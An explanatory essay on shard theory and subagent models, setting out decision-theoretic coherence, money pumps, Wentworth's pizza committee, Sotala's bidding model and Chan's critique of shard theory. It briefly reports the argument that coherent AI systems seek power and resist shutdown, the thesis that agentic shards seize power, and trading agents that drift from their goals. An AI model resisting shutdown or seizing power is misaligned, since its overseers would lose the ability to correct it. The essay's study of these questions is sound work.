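# Shard theory and subagent models as forecasts of context-dependent AI values

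## What it means for an AI's values to be coherent, and what counts as predicting it

Shard theory and subagent models are related accounts of how a mind comes to want things. Both describe a mind as many parts with different aims rather than one agent with a single fixed goal. In a subagent model, the parts behave somewhat like members of a committee. In shard theory, they are "shards", learned influences on decisions that become active in situations like those in which training reinforced them. Writers on AI safety have applied both accounts to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which are trained first on huge quantities of text and then on how to respond. If such a system has many partial aims, its values should shift with the situation.

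A long-standing argument in AI safety holds that sufficiently advanced systems will be coherent, acting as though they were maximising a single quantity, and that such systems are likely to seek power and resist shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out this argument in order to attack it in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Incoherence has drawbacks too. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that nobody can trust an agent whose choice in one situation gives no clue to its choice in the next.

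In the broadest sense, coherence is the degree to which a system's choices are consistent with one fixed ranking of outcomes. Researchers use the word for several things they measure, which explains some of the apparent conflict between their results.

### Preferences, utility functions and the money pump

The vocabulary comes from decision theory, in which an agent prefers A to B if it would choose A over B. "Prefer" need not mean more than that when applied to a language model. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) say only that a model's choices look as if some ordering of the options had produced them.

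Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, it has a preference cycle. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them; otherwise it has a preference gap. When both properties hold over a finite list of outcomes, a utility function can represent the preferences by assigning numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers the outcome with the higher number. Only the order of the numbers matters. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) calls preferences with these two properties "coherent preferences". Gambles require two further conditions. Independence means that mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a choice does not change which side the agent prefers. Continuity means that a small enough chance of something much worse or much better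 does not overturn a preference. An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.

An agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited, as an example in Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) shows. A new professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate post at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant post at $6,000, each time for the prestige, but prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays so much more. The professor starts with a contract for the full professorship and pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post, $20 to swap that for the associate post, and $20 to get the full professorship back. The professor now has the original contract but $60 less, and the dean can repeat the offers. A professor with foresight would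 stop after one swap, so Gustafsson rearranges the offers. The dean first offers the full professorship, which the professor already holds, for a small charge. If the professor declines, the dean offers the associate post, and if the professor declines that too, the dean offers to swap the full professorship for the assistant post. The professor would accept this last swap and, foreseeing that, would take the associate post at the middle step. Foreseeing that in turn, the professor pays the charge at the first step, even though turning down every offer would have kept the full professorship for free.

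Preference gaps are harder to exploit. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who is indifferent between them will take the egg if a dollar is added to it. If the dollar doesn't settle the choice, the person has a preference gap. An exploiter could offer the album for the egg, and then the egg minus a dollar for the album, but the person's preferences don't require them to accept both trades. Thornley adds that the person can rule out the loss by never taking an option worse than one they have already turned down. Gustafsson rejects such policies because a rational choice, in his view, depends only on the options still available, and he builds a more elaborate money pump that works if that is right. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) supports Thornley's position and adds that many decision theorists do not regard completeness as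 a requirement of rationality. This matters for subagent models because a committee that acts only by unanimous consent will have gaps wherever its members disagree.

### Four properties that share one name

The narrowest form of coherence is the absence of cycles within one set of questions, where a cycle means choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. *Utility Engineering* had 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and estimated how often the choices among any three outcomes formed a cycle. Random choices would do so 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cyclic, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%. Another method fits a utility function to some of the answers and uses it to predict the rest. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), such functions correctly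 predicted an average of 94.4% of the held-out choices across seven models and four subjects. Ajayi and colleagues object that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of answers is easy and proves little. Their test uses seven versions of a statement, each with its attractive feature slightly stronger than the last, and checks that the model never becomes less likely to choose the statement over the same alternative as the feature gets stronger.

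Stability under rewording is a separate property. A model has it if its answers stay the same when the experimenter changes only the phrasing, the labels or the order of the options. A model that lacks it can produce cycles that have nothing to do with its values. For example, a model that always picks the first option will answer A, B and C when asked "A or B", "B or C" and "C or A", which is a cycle. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that models with a strong bias towards one position were more likely to have cycles. Across its 20 models, cycles became rarer with capability on one set of questions (a correlation of −0.67). On another set, after the analysis excluded the heavily biased models, the correlation was only −0.25, well within the range of chance.

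A model can pass both of these checks and still rank the same options differently when its task changes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put identical questions to models that were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They point out that earlier robustness checks had mostly varied incidental features, such as option order, and kept the task the same. Keeping the same ranking across situations is the kind of coherence that shard theory and subagent models give most reason to doubt. Values are context-dependent when their influence on choice changes with the situation in a regular way, rather than at random.

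Finally, coherence can mean pursuing one goal over time. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes trading agents instructed to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund. Recent models kept to the goal under pressure, but often abandoned it after reading a record in which a weaker agent had drifted. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) study failures instead. They run a model on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into bias, which recurs on every run, and variance, which differs from run to run. Their "error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 if the model always goes wrong in the same way and 1 if all of its error is inconsistent. This is at best a proxy for a persistent goal, because it needs a right answer to measure against and doesn't involve ranking outcomes. A model whose values changed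 reliably with the context could therefore score 0 in each context.

Strong coherence, which means approximately maximising one fixed utility function in all situations, would require all four properties. Evidence that an AI has one of them may not settle whether it has the others.

### Honesty and kindness: a worked example

Suppose a model can reply to the author of a weak novel in three ways, each with a score for honesty and a score for kindness. It gives honesty a weight of 0.8 and kindness 0.2 when the author is a professional editor, and swaps the weights when the author is a nervous beginner. A blunt reply that scores 0.9 for honesty and 0.2 for kindness gets a total of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 with the editor, and the other totals are calculated the same way.

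| Reply | Honesty | Kindness | Total with the editor | Total with the beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| B (mixed) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C (gentle) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.76 |

Suppose a model prefers A to B and B to C when it works with an editor, and has the reverse ranking when it works with a beginner. Each ranking is complete and transitive, so a utility function fits it exactly. But if an experimenter tests A against B and B against C in the editor's context, and A against C in the beginner's, the model will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences form a cycle, even though no single answer was noisy or confused.

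A model could rank options consistently within each of two contexts but reverse the ranking between them. Two experimenters who each tested a different context would both report perfect coherence, but they would report opposite values. High coherence within one context is therefore compatible with context-dependent values and cannot by itself count against them. Averaging across the contexts would also hide the difference, because if half the questions came from each context, the model's choices would split evenly on every pair of options and it would look indifferent.

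Language models sometimes give cyclic preferences. When Chawla and colleagues asked GPT-OSS 20B which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. They think such cycles arise because language models combine several rankings, as elections do. Ramon Llull saw in the thirteenth century, in his work on church elections, that pooling the votes of people with transitive rankings can produce a cycle, and Condorcet later made the paradox precise. Chawla and colleagues' statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single ranking plus random noise in nearly every case, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted the answers better. The cycles persisted when the wording and order of options were held fixed, so changes in the prompt did not cause them. This result supports plural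 rankings but does not yet show that the rankings change in a regular way with the situation.

A defender of the single-goal picture can answer the worked example by including the context in the outcomes. "A blunt reply to an editor" and "a blunt reply to a beginner" are then different outcomes, and one fixed utility function covers every choice without a cycle. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson warns that without some limit on this move, any sequence of choices could pass as rational. He therefore treats two outcomes as distinct only where a rational agent may care about the difference. The difference between the editor and the beginner plausibly meets that standard. It is much harder to see why the relative value of lives in two regions should depend on whether the model is writing a news article or a Reddit post. Still, either camp can redescribe many patterns of choice in its own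 terms, so it matters what each predicted before the data came in.

### Prediction, accommodation and the tests for a forecast

A prediction is a claim made before the result is known, while an accommodation is fitted to the result afterwards. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether predictions deserve more credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the disagreement to William Whewell, who held that a theory cannot predict a surprising fact by luck, and John Stuart Mill, who thought such successes impressed only the ignorant. Hitchcock and Sober give a more modern reason to be cautious about accommodation in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. A theorist who builds a theory around noisy data may fit the noise along with the pattern.

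John Worrall's version of the point, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bears most directly on theories of value. A theory's core claim often leaves some quantities open. For example, the wave theory of light does not fix the wavelength of sodium light. An experimenter can calculate it from a pattern of light and dark fringes, but those fringes then give no independent support to the wave theory itself. Similarly, "values depend on context" is a core claim that leaves the weights open. After seeing a model choose A in one place and C in another, anyone can pick weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to fit. Accommodation can still provide strong support for some claims. In Deborah Mayo's example, a claim about a class's average test score is as well supported as a claim can be when it is calculated directly from the students' scores.

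Four tests apply to any claim that shard theory or a subagent model forecast a result. One is whether the author published the forecast before the result. Dates are easy to check for essays and forum posts, but they are not conclusive. In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes distinguishes evidence that was unknown when a theory was proposed from evidence that the theory was not built to fit. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit before Einstein explained it, but it still counted in his favour, partly because he had not used it to construct general relativity. Conversely, an author may publish before one experiment but after seeing three others like it.

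The claim should also specify which contexts shift which values, as in "kindness will gain weight when the user mentions a bereavement." Predicting only that "the model will be inconsistent somewhere" doesn't constrain the weight of any particular value in any particular context.

Another test is whether the claim forbids anything. Karl Popper argued in *Science as Falsification* that every good theory forbids certain things from happening, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. The honesty and kindness model passes this test even if its weights are left open. As long as the two weights add up to 1, B scores 0.50 and the better of A and C scores at least 0.55, so B, the mixed reply, can never come first. If the AI preferred B to both A and C in even one context, that would refute the account, or at least the scores it assigns.

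The hardest test of a forecast is whether rival views predicted the same thing. In Mayo's terms, a hypothesis has survived a severe test only if it would probably have failed had it been false. Shard theory and subagent models have several rivals here. Trhlik and colleagues expect values to vary because models learn from sources with different outlooks, such as Reddit users. Others think a language model performs many possible characters and has no stable identity underneath. Both views predict that values shift with context, without invoking shards or committees of subagents. Finding that a model's values change with the situation is therefore only weak evidence for shard theory over these rivals. The evidence would be much stronger if the changes matched what training had reinforced in each situation.

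## Subagent models up to 2021: a mind as a committee

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the mind as a crowd of simple parts in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In one passage, he is getting sleepy while working on a problem, so he imagines that a rival, Professor Challenger, is about to solve it first, and his anger keeps him awake. He proposed that the part of him responsible for work could not switch off sleep directly, so it used anger to do so. He thought that if any part of a mind could directly control the others, the person would soon wear out their body or pick endless fights.

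In 2019 two writers on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, developed more specific versions of the idea. John Wentworth derived subagents from the mathematics of preference, while Kaj Sotala drew on neuroscience, psychotherapy and machine learning. Both used the term "subagents", but their models lead to different forecasts.

### Wentworth's pizza committee

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth argued that a financial market has no utility function and that the same may be true of people. The sequel, *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), describes the puzzle that Wentworth began with. Markets are very hard to exploit, and a loose reading of the money-pump argument suggests that anything so hard to exploit must maximise a utility function.

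The essay's main example is an agent that can have a plain cheese pizza or one with pepperoni, mushroom, or both. The agent will swap the plain pizza for any of the others, and either single-topping pizza for the one with both. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse.

No utility function over the four pizzas fits this behaviour. If pepperoni and mushroom had different utilities, the agent would trade the lower one for the higher. If their utilities were equal, the agent would be indifferent and would not object to a free swap in either direction. But this agent refuses both swaps, so it has a preference gap.

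One can still assign numbers that respect the preferences the agent does have, which Wentworth calls a "weak" utility function. For example, plain could get 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both 3. But swapping the 1 and the 2 would work equally well. Either choice implies a hidden preference between the two toppings, when the agent would actually keep whichever one it has.

A committee of two reproduces the behaviour exactly. One member gives a utility of 1 to any pizza with pepperoni and 0 to any without, and the other member does the same for mushroom. The committee accepts a swap only if it lowers neither member's utility.

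| Agent has | Offer | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Pepperoni | +1 | 0 | Accept |
| Pepperoni | Both | 0 | +1 | Accept |
| Pepperoni | Mushroom | −1 | +1 | Refuse |
| Mushroom | Pepperoni | +1 | −1 | Refuse |
| Both | Mushroom | −1 | 0 | Refuse |

Nobody can exploit the committee because each member vetoes any trade that would lower its utility, so no series of trades can leave a member worse off than at the start. If Gustafsson's professor had been such a committee, one member who cared about money would have blocked the dean's round of trades. The veto rule also ensures that the committee follows Thornley's recommendation in *There are no coherence theorems* never to take an option worse than one already turned down. When the committee refuses an offer, some member would have lost by it, and that member will veto any later trade that would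 leave it as badly off as the refused offer would have.

Wentworth's construction works for any preferences over a finite list of options, as long as they contain no cycles. The "order dimension" of the preferences is the smallest number of members needed to represent them. It can be small even when the agent leaves many pairs of options unranked. For example, an agent that refuses to trade beauty for lives or lives for beauty has endless pairs of outcomes it cannot rank, but two members are enough to represent it.

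Sometimes a committee needs more than two members. Suppose there are three toppings, and the agent accepts a swap only if it keeps every topping it has. If it has only pepperoni, it refuses a pizza with mushroom and olives, so some member must rank pepperoni above that pair. Similarly, some member must rank mushroom above the pair of pepperoni and olives, and some member must rank olives above the pair of pepperoni and mushroom. With only two members, one must have two of these rankings, say the first two. This member must also rank pepperoni above mushroom alone, since no member objects to an extra topping. By the same reasoning, it ranks mushroom above pepperoni, which is a contradiction.

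The number of members matters for forecasting. A theorist can find a committee to fit any finite set of choices without cycles after seeing them, so a preference gap in an AI doesn't support any particular list of members. The model can be proved wrong if its author names the members, or at least limits their number, before seeing the choices. For example, the agent with three toppings would refute a prediction that it has two members.

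### What the committee allows and forbids

A committee may have preference gaps, and what it ends up with may depend on what it had first. If it starts with a plain pizza and someone offers it mushroom before pepperoni, it will take the mushroom and then refuse the pepperoni. If the offers come in the other order, it will end up with pepperoni.

The committee's preferences cannot form cycles. Because its members and their aims are fixed, if it ever makes a swap that benefits a member, it will never make the opposite swap, whatever the situation.

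*Why Subagents?* extends the model to preferences that depend on the agent's past. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Wentworth treats "New York, reached from Washington" and "New York, reached from Philadelphia" as two different states. The traveller cannot go directly between them and so has no preference between them, which removes the apparent inconsistency. In a market, the hidden part of the state is the distribution of wealth. Two markets with identical prices may hold different portfolios because different traders got rich in the past.

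This extension makes the ban on cycles weaker than it sounds. A system that goes round a cycle once, notices the loss and stops has changed its internal state, so under a full description it never returned to its starting state. The clearest violation is a system that keeps going round at a loss. A theorist who can split states after seeing the data can explain away much more, just as adding the context to the outcomes let a single utility function fit the example of the editor and the beginner.

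The 2019 argument also leaves out uncertainty. It covers agents whose choices are deterministic, and Wentworth described extending it to probabilistic beliefs as a wide-open problem. This is a serious gap for applying the model to language models, which may answer the same question differently on different runs.

### Sotala's competing bids

Sotala's essays, which are about people, came out a few months before Wentworth's. *Sequence introduction* (2019) says that treating a person as an agent with beliefs and goals is a useful simplification that sometimes fails, and sets out to supply the missing detail. In an encyclopedia entry, Sotala notes that subagents can be passive, for example different sets of beliefs that a single system uses one at a time.

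Internal Family Systems is a school of psychotherapy that treats a patient's mind as a collection of parts, some of which protect the patient from painful memories. *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019) explains the idea with an imaginary robot. The robot learns by trial and error but needs to avoid catastrophes, so its designer gives it a fear model that recognises signs of danger. "Managers" steer the robot away from situations that would set off the fear, and "firefighters" try to end the fear once it starts. A planner looks for the greatest reward but has few votes on what the robot does.

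These parts vote on what enters a shared workspace that holds one item at a time. At each step the robot picks an item at random, with probability proportional to its votes. It carries out an intention only if that intention stays in the workspace for several steps. The votes depend on the situation, and the fear model gets more votes when something activates it more strongly.

Suppose an intention has to win three draws in a row. With three quarters of the votes, it succeeds 42% of the time (0.75³), and with one quarter, less than 2% of the time (0.25³). So a new situation can make a common action rare even though the robot has learned nothing. The robot may also act differently when the situation and the votes are the same, because the draw is random.

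Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019) applies a similar picture to the brain. It attributes akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment, to disagreement among subagents. The essay draws on a model of the basal ganglia, which help to select actions. In this model, different brain systems send bids for or against an action, and a winning bid suppresses its rivals. For example, a diner's hunger wins until velociraptors charge in through the restaurant window, when the threat system makes a much stronger bid and the diner runs.

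Reinforcement changes the weight of the bids. Someone who looks at their phone when bored, and often finds something interesting, strengthens that habit. Boredom can trigger this habit directly, without any planning. If the person decides that letting their mind wander would be better, a slower planning system has to detect the boredom and bid for the new behaviour. If the new behaviour turns out to be more pleasant, reinforcement raises its weight until it wins without the planner's help. Sotala quotes neuroscientists who say that long practice, predictable tasks and stress all favour habit over planning. Rats under chronic stress, for example, respond less to changes in an outcome's value.

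In this model, a person can rank the same options differently in different situations and keep a habit that their own planner considers worse. They can also get stuck in wasteful loops. *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* describes a robot whose fear of stoves makes it run away from making breakfast and calm itself by looking at pictures of other robots. A fear of failure then drives it back to the stove, which frightens it again.

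*Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* defines coherence as switching to a better strategy on becoming aware of it, which is closer to pursuing goals well over time than to having no circular preferences. Sotala argues that people can do this when the mind as a whole considers the new behaviour sufficiently likely to be better, no heavily weighted part blocks it, and they have enough slack in their lives to try it. Because urgent concerns get more weight, the contest between subagents' bids can approximate an expected utility calculation.

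Some of the model's claims could be refuted. The model would be less credible if reward in a given situation made a response less influential there, or if stress made people less dependent on habit. But much of it can fit almost any behavior. Sotala's character Eric learned as a child that disagreeing was unsafe, so he says yes to every request. When that overloads him, he avoids people who might ask for things, and when that fails, he becomes exhausted and depressed, which gives him an excuse. The essay explains each response by adding a new "protector", a part that exists to prevent some past harm from recurring. Without independent evidence of the protectors, these explanations only fit behavior that is already known. Sotala acknowledged in *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* that there was conspicuously little peer-reviewed support for the therapy's model and that the robot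 showed only why something like it could be true.

### The same parts under different rules

The rule for combining subagents can matter more than the subagents themselves. Suppose three subagents have equal influence, and the first ranks three options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. If they vote on each pair, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. With Sotala's random draw, the system would make each of these choices two thirds of the time, so its most frequent choices would form a cycle. Under Wentworth's rule, the same subagents would never trade one option for another, because at least one of them would object. So a cycle in an AI's choices would be evidence against a fixed committee that must agree unanimously, but not against subagents in general.

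The models also differ on whether an AI's first draft matters in the honesty and kindness example. The blunt reply was the most honest, the gentle reply was the kindest, and the mixed reply came between them on both counts. If an AI had already drafted one of these and could replace it, a committee with one member for honesty and one for kindness would keep the draft, whoever the novelist was, because any replacement would make one member worse off. If the two aims instead made bids weighted by the situation, the AI would tend to switch to the blunt reply for the editor and the gentle reply for the beginner, whatever its first draft. An experimenter could tell the models apart by varying the first draft and the novelist separately.

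An AI with shifting weights could also be exploited. Someone who controlled which reader it had in mind could charge it a small fee to replace the blunt draft with the gentle one, then switch the reader and charge it again to change the draft back. A fixed committee would avoid this loss by refusing the first trade.

### Whether the committee is too coherent

Critics object that the committee model assumes people's preferences are more consistent over time and across situations than they are. Preferences change as people get older, and a desire may be strong in one setting and almost absent in another. A committee whose members have permanent aims and vetoes cannot represent these changes. The changes are not obviously a defect, since an intelligent creature may benefit from values that adapt.

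In a related comment on *Why Subagents?*, a reader wrote that unanimous agreement seemed to describe an unusually unified mind, whereas people who struggle with akrasia have something more like a tug-of-war between groups of subagents. Another commenter replied that the agreement need not be literally unanimous, because only some subagents are strong enough to block a decision in a given situation, and those subagents by themselves look like a committee with vetoes.

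That reply may be a fair description of a single decision, but it loses the guarantee that made the committee attractive, which was that nobody could exploit it. The proof required every member to keep its veto throughout. If only honesty is strong enough to block a change when the reader is an editor, and only kindness when the reader is a beginner, the committee's membership changes with the reader, and the AI would again pay to swap its drafts back and forth.

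One can also doubt that the agent contains subagents at all. It could refuse to swap pepperoni for mushroom because it lacks information about them or the time to compare them. The mathematics shows only that a committee would make the same choices. *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth's 2021 post placing the argument in a wider research programme, concedes that it says very little about internal architecture.

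### What the two authors said about trained networks

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth applied the committee model to markets and humans. AI appears there mainly as a tool for testing a prediction about people. Wentworth imagined a future AI that could scan a whole human brain and calculate its preferences, and bet that the result would look more like several optimisers negotiating than like a single one.

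By September 2021 the claim had become broader. *Selection Theorems* discusses what kinds of agent a selection process will tend to produce, and lists "ML training" as such a process alongside natural selection and economic profitability. For any strategy that doesn't fit the committee form, some other strategy is strictly better, so selection should favour the better one, all else equal. *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, posted the following month, proposes that an agent's goal should produce a set of utilities, one for each subagent, and cites how well this matches human values as support. Wentworth still considered it an open question whether trained networks contained subagents.

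So a general expectation about trained systems was on record before the experiments on language models, but it did not name any values or contexts. It also depended on training to weed out wasteful behaviour. In the discussion under *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, Edouard Harris remarked that training a neural network is selection without competition. A trader who trades in circles loses money to other traders, but training may not penalise a text-predicting model for similar behaviour. If it doesn't, the argument gives little reason to expect the model's preferences to be free of cycles.

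Sotala's robot borrows from machine-learning research, including a 2016 proposal for remembering dangerous situations and a 2017 system in which one component learned to block actions that a human overseer would reject. *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* argues that subagents might easily emerge from basic machine-learning principles. But in the story a designer installs the fear model and the machinery that creates the managers, and the story is meant to make a theory of human minds plausible. The 2019 essays do not forecast which values a neural network would learn in ordinary training, though they describe a mechanism that could be used to make such a forecast, in which reward strengthens a response in the kind of situation where the reward came.

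## Shard theory in 2022: values as learned, contextually activated influences

Shard theory starts from much the same mechanism as Sotala's essays. Quintin Pope, then a computer science doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, set out the theory in the second half of 2022. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a sequence of posts that began in July, treats humans as a neglected source of evidence about how a learning system acquires values.

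A short summary of the central post, CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), gives friendship as an example. Someone sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward circuitry responds. The thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, then become more likely in similar situations. If this happens often enough, it leaves what Pope and Turner call a shard, a lasting influence on the person's decisions.

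### How a baby comes to want juice

The theory assumes that the cortex starts out more or less random, that it learns by predicting its own sensory input, and that hardwired circuits reinforce the thoughts and actions that come just before a reward. Genes can make sugar rewarding, but they can't build in a desire for juice pouches, because the concept of a juice pouch won't form at a predictable place in the brain.

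Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who tastes juice. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever computation led to drinking the juice, something like "if there is juice in front of me, grab it and drink". At this stage, this influence is only a reflex and has no effect when no juice is in sight.

Meanwhile the baby is learning to predict the world and keep track of things it can't see. Suppose it knows there is juice behind it and happens to turn around. It sees the juice, and the old reflex takes over. The reward now also strengthens turning around when the baby believes the juice is behind it. After many such episodes, the influence depends on the baby's concept of juice and no longer on a particular sight.

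The baby then learns to plan, since it can already predict what its movements will bring into view. By this time it has other shards too, perhaps one for toys and one for friendly adults, and the active shards "bid" for plans. Bidding is a metaphor for how a shard influences the baby's thinking. The juice shard does this in ways that made juice-drinking plans more likely in the past, for instance by bringing a memory of juice to mind. It is no more likely to use an untried way of influencing the planner that might work than to use a random alternative.

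A baby that kept turning back and forth between the juice and an adult would get neither, so reinforcement also discourages dithering. The first version of the theory therefore already included some pressure towards coherence, or sticking to a plan once it has started. But it gave no reason to expect the baby to rank juice and company the same way in different contexts, such as the kitchen and the park.

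A state of mind can also activate a shard. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope described a shard that activates when a person's thoughts turn rude and steers those thoughts elsewhere. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, mentioned people who keep Oreos out of the house because they know they would eat them. Pope replied that avoiding Oreos this way would be pointless for someone with one fixed utility for eating Oreos and another for being fit, since seeing an Oreo would not change which was greater. Keeping them out of the house makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates a shard that otherwise has no influence, and the shards active during calmer reflection steer the person away from seeing one.

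Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) applies the theory to an imaginary robot that is rewarded for approaching diamonds. Its trainers penalise it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs, or a white shiny object that isn't a diamond, so only the presence of a diamond separates the rewarded cases from the others. Turner expects the robot's first shard to amount to "if a diamond is nearby, move towards it". This forecast would be wrong if a robot trained this way went after sapphires. Turner presented the story as a plausible sketch with many invented details, and thought that advanced AI was more likely to come from language models.

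### How a shard differs from a subagent

Shard theory makes weaker assumptions than a subagent model about what the parts of a mind are like, but stronger ones about where they come from. A shard doesn't need a utility function or a permanent veto, both of which every member of Wentworth's pizza committee has. Pope and Turner wrote that shards are not full subagents, and estimated that most of them optimise only in the sense that a thermostat or a bacterium does. Shards usually influence a shared planner instead of doing their own planning, and many are inactive most of the time. However, every shard must have grown out of past reinforcement, whereas a subagent model can include drives that evolution built in.

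Shard theory differs much less from Sotala's model. When Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, contrasted shards with subagents in December 2022, Sotala commented that a subagent could also lie dormant for long periods, and that some of the subagents in the 2019 essays were habits that merely carried out reinforced strategies. Chan agreed that this work was closer to shard theory than to the subagent models he had meant, such as Wentworth's. An experiment might therefore favour shard theory over a model of a fixed committee, but it is hard to think of one that would favour it over Sotala's model of competing bids.

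Chan also observed that the theory did not specify what form the bids take, how much weight each shard has, or how the bids combine into an action. These details can completely change the forecast. Suppose a baby can drink its juice, play with its toys, or carry the juice to the toys, and two active shards score the options as follows.

| Option | Juice shard | Toy shard | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
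| Drink the juice | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Play with the toys | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Carry the juice to the toys | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In one version of the theory, the baby picks one active shard at random and does what that shard favours. If the shards are equally strong, the baby drinks half the time and plays half the time. It never carries the juice to the toys, because neither shard ranks that option first. In another version, the shards' scores for each option are added together and the baby chooses using the softmax rule, which makes each option's probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. The baby then carries the juice to the toys 58% of the time and does each of the other things 21% of the time. With the same two shards, the theory predicts either no compromises or mostly compromises, depending on a rule that Pope and Turner had not specified.

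### The nine theses

Chan condensed the theory into nine theses and criticised each. Chan, who was not a member of Pope and Turner's group, warned that the list probably misrepresented their beliefs in places. The left column below paraphrases the theses, and the right column suggests evidence that would count against each.

| Thesis | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. Agents are well modelled as made of shards, which are contextually activated influences on decisions. | A system that ranks options the same way in every situation, even early in training |
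| 2. Shards mostly care about concepts in the agent's model of the world, not about raw sensations or reward. | Learned aims that mostly attach to particular sensations |
| 3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped. | Influences on planning that bear no relation to past reward |
| 4. The reward function is a poor description of what the agent ends up pursuing. | Agents that usually seek reward itself in new situations |
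| 5. Agentic shards will seize power. | Reflex-like shards that keep their influence however long training lasts |
| 6. Values depend heavily on the path that training takes and relatively little on the network's architecture. | The same values whatever the order of experiences, or different values when only the architecture changes |
| 7. Designers can reliably shape final values by changing the reward schedule. | Values that vary unpredictably under the same schedule |
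| 8. Goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a different goal from the intended one, is not a problem for alignment. | Unwanted goals that a careful choice of rewards cannot prevent |
| 9. Shard theory is a good model of how human values form. | Complex human values that do not depend on what a person has learned |

Most researchers already accepted part of thesis 4, that an AI can learn to pursue something other than its reward. Pope and Turner also said that this should be the normal result. Chan disagreed, arguing that a robot trained on one task can succeed by pursuing any of many things that happen to accompany reward in that task, but that fewer of them still accompany reward when the tasks become more varied. Training on varied tasks should therefore favour agents that pursue something very close to reward. If Chan was right, values would become more uniform as training broadened,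 for a reason unrelated to shards.

Theses 6 and 7 are difficult to reconcile, because values that depend on the exact course of training may be impossible to steer. Chan gave an example from small networks that learn a simple kind of arithmetic by combining waves of a few frequencies. One such network used five main frequencies. When Chan trained four more that differed only in their random starting points, three of them used four frequencies and the other used three. The result shows that the same training can produce different internal mechanisms, though learning arithmetic is very different from learning values.

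A reader of *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* was unsure whether early lessons would have such lasting effects in large networks. Each training step changes a large network only slightly, so the network may strengthen every useful hypothesis at once instead of building on the one that got ahead first. The reader added that larger networks usually train on more data, which might make the early lessons last after all. This uncertainty affects thesis 5, in which some shards pull ahead of the rest.

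### From many influences to one

Although Thesis 1 suggests that an AI's values will vary with the situation, this variation should fade under Thesis 5. An agentic shard pursues its aim strategically in all situations, partly by keeping rival shards inactive. In Chan's example, a health shard steers a person away from the candy store, so the candy shard never activates. The candy shard therefore isn't reinforced, while the health shard keeps getting stronger. Chan thought that regularisation, the tendency of many training methods to remove unneeded machinery, might speed up this process.

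Chan illustrated this with a toy model in which each shard has a single score and the agent follows one shard's advice, chosen by the softmax rule. If two shards both have a score of 1, each wins half the time. Suppose the agentic shard's score rises while the other's stays at 1. At a score of 2 the agentic shard wins 73% of the time, at 3 it wins 88%, and at 4 it wins 95%:

*e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + *e*¹) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7) ≈ 0.95

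In the toy model, strengthening one shard also makes behavior more coherent across situations. Suppose the health shard competes with a candy shard in one situation and a video-game shard in another, each with a score of 1. When the health shard's score is also 1, the person follows it in both situations only a quarter of the time. When its score is 4, they do so 91% of the time. As the health shard strengthens, someone observing both situations would see context-dependent values give way to something close to a single goal.

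This result depends on how many shards are active at once. An agentic shard with a score of 4 would win only half the time against 20 active rivals with scores of 1. The result also depends on the rivals' scores staying constant, which happens only if the agent can avoid the situations that reinforce them. A person can walk past the candy store, but a language model in ordinary training has to respond to every prompt it gets. If reward keeps strengthening one influence on coding prompts and another on prompts about grief, neither weakens, and thesis 5 loses its main mechanism. The argument applies better to agents that choose what to do next over long periods.

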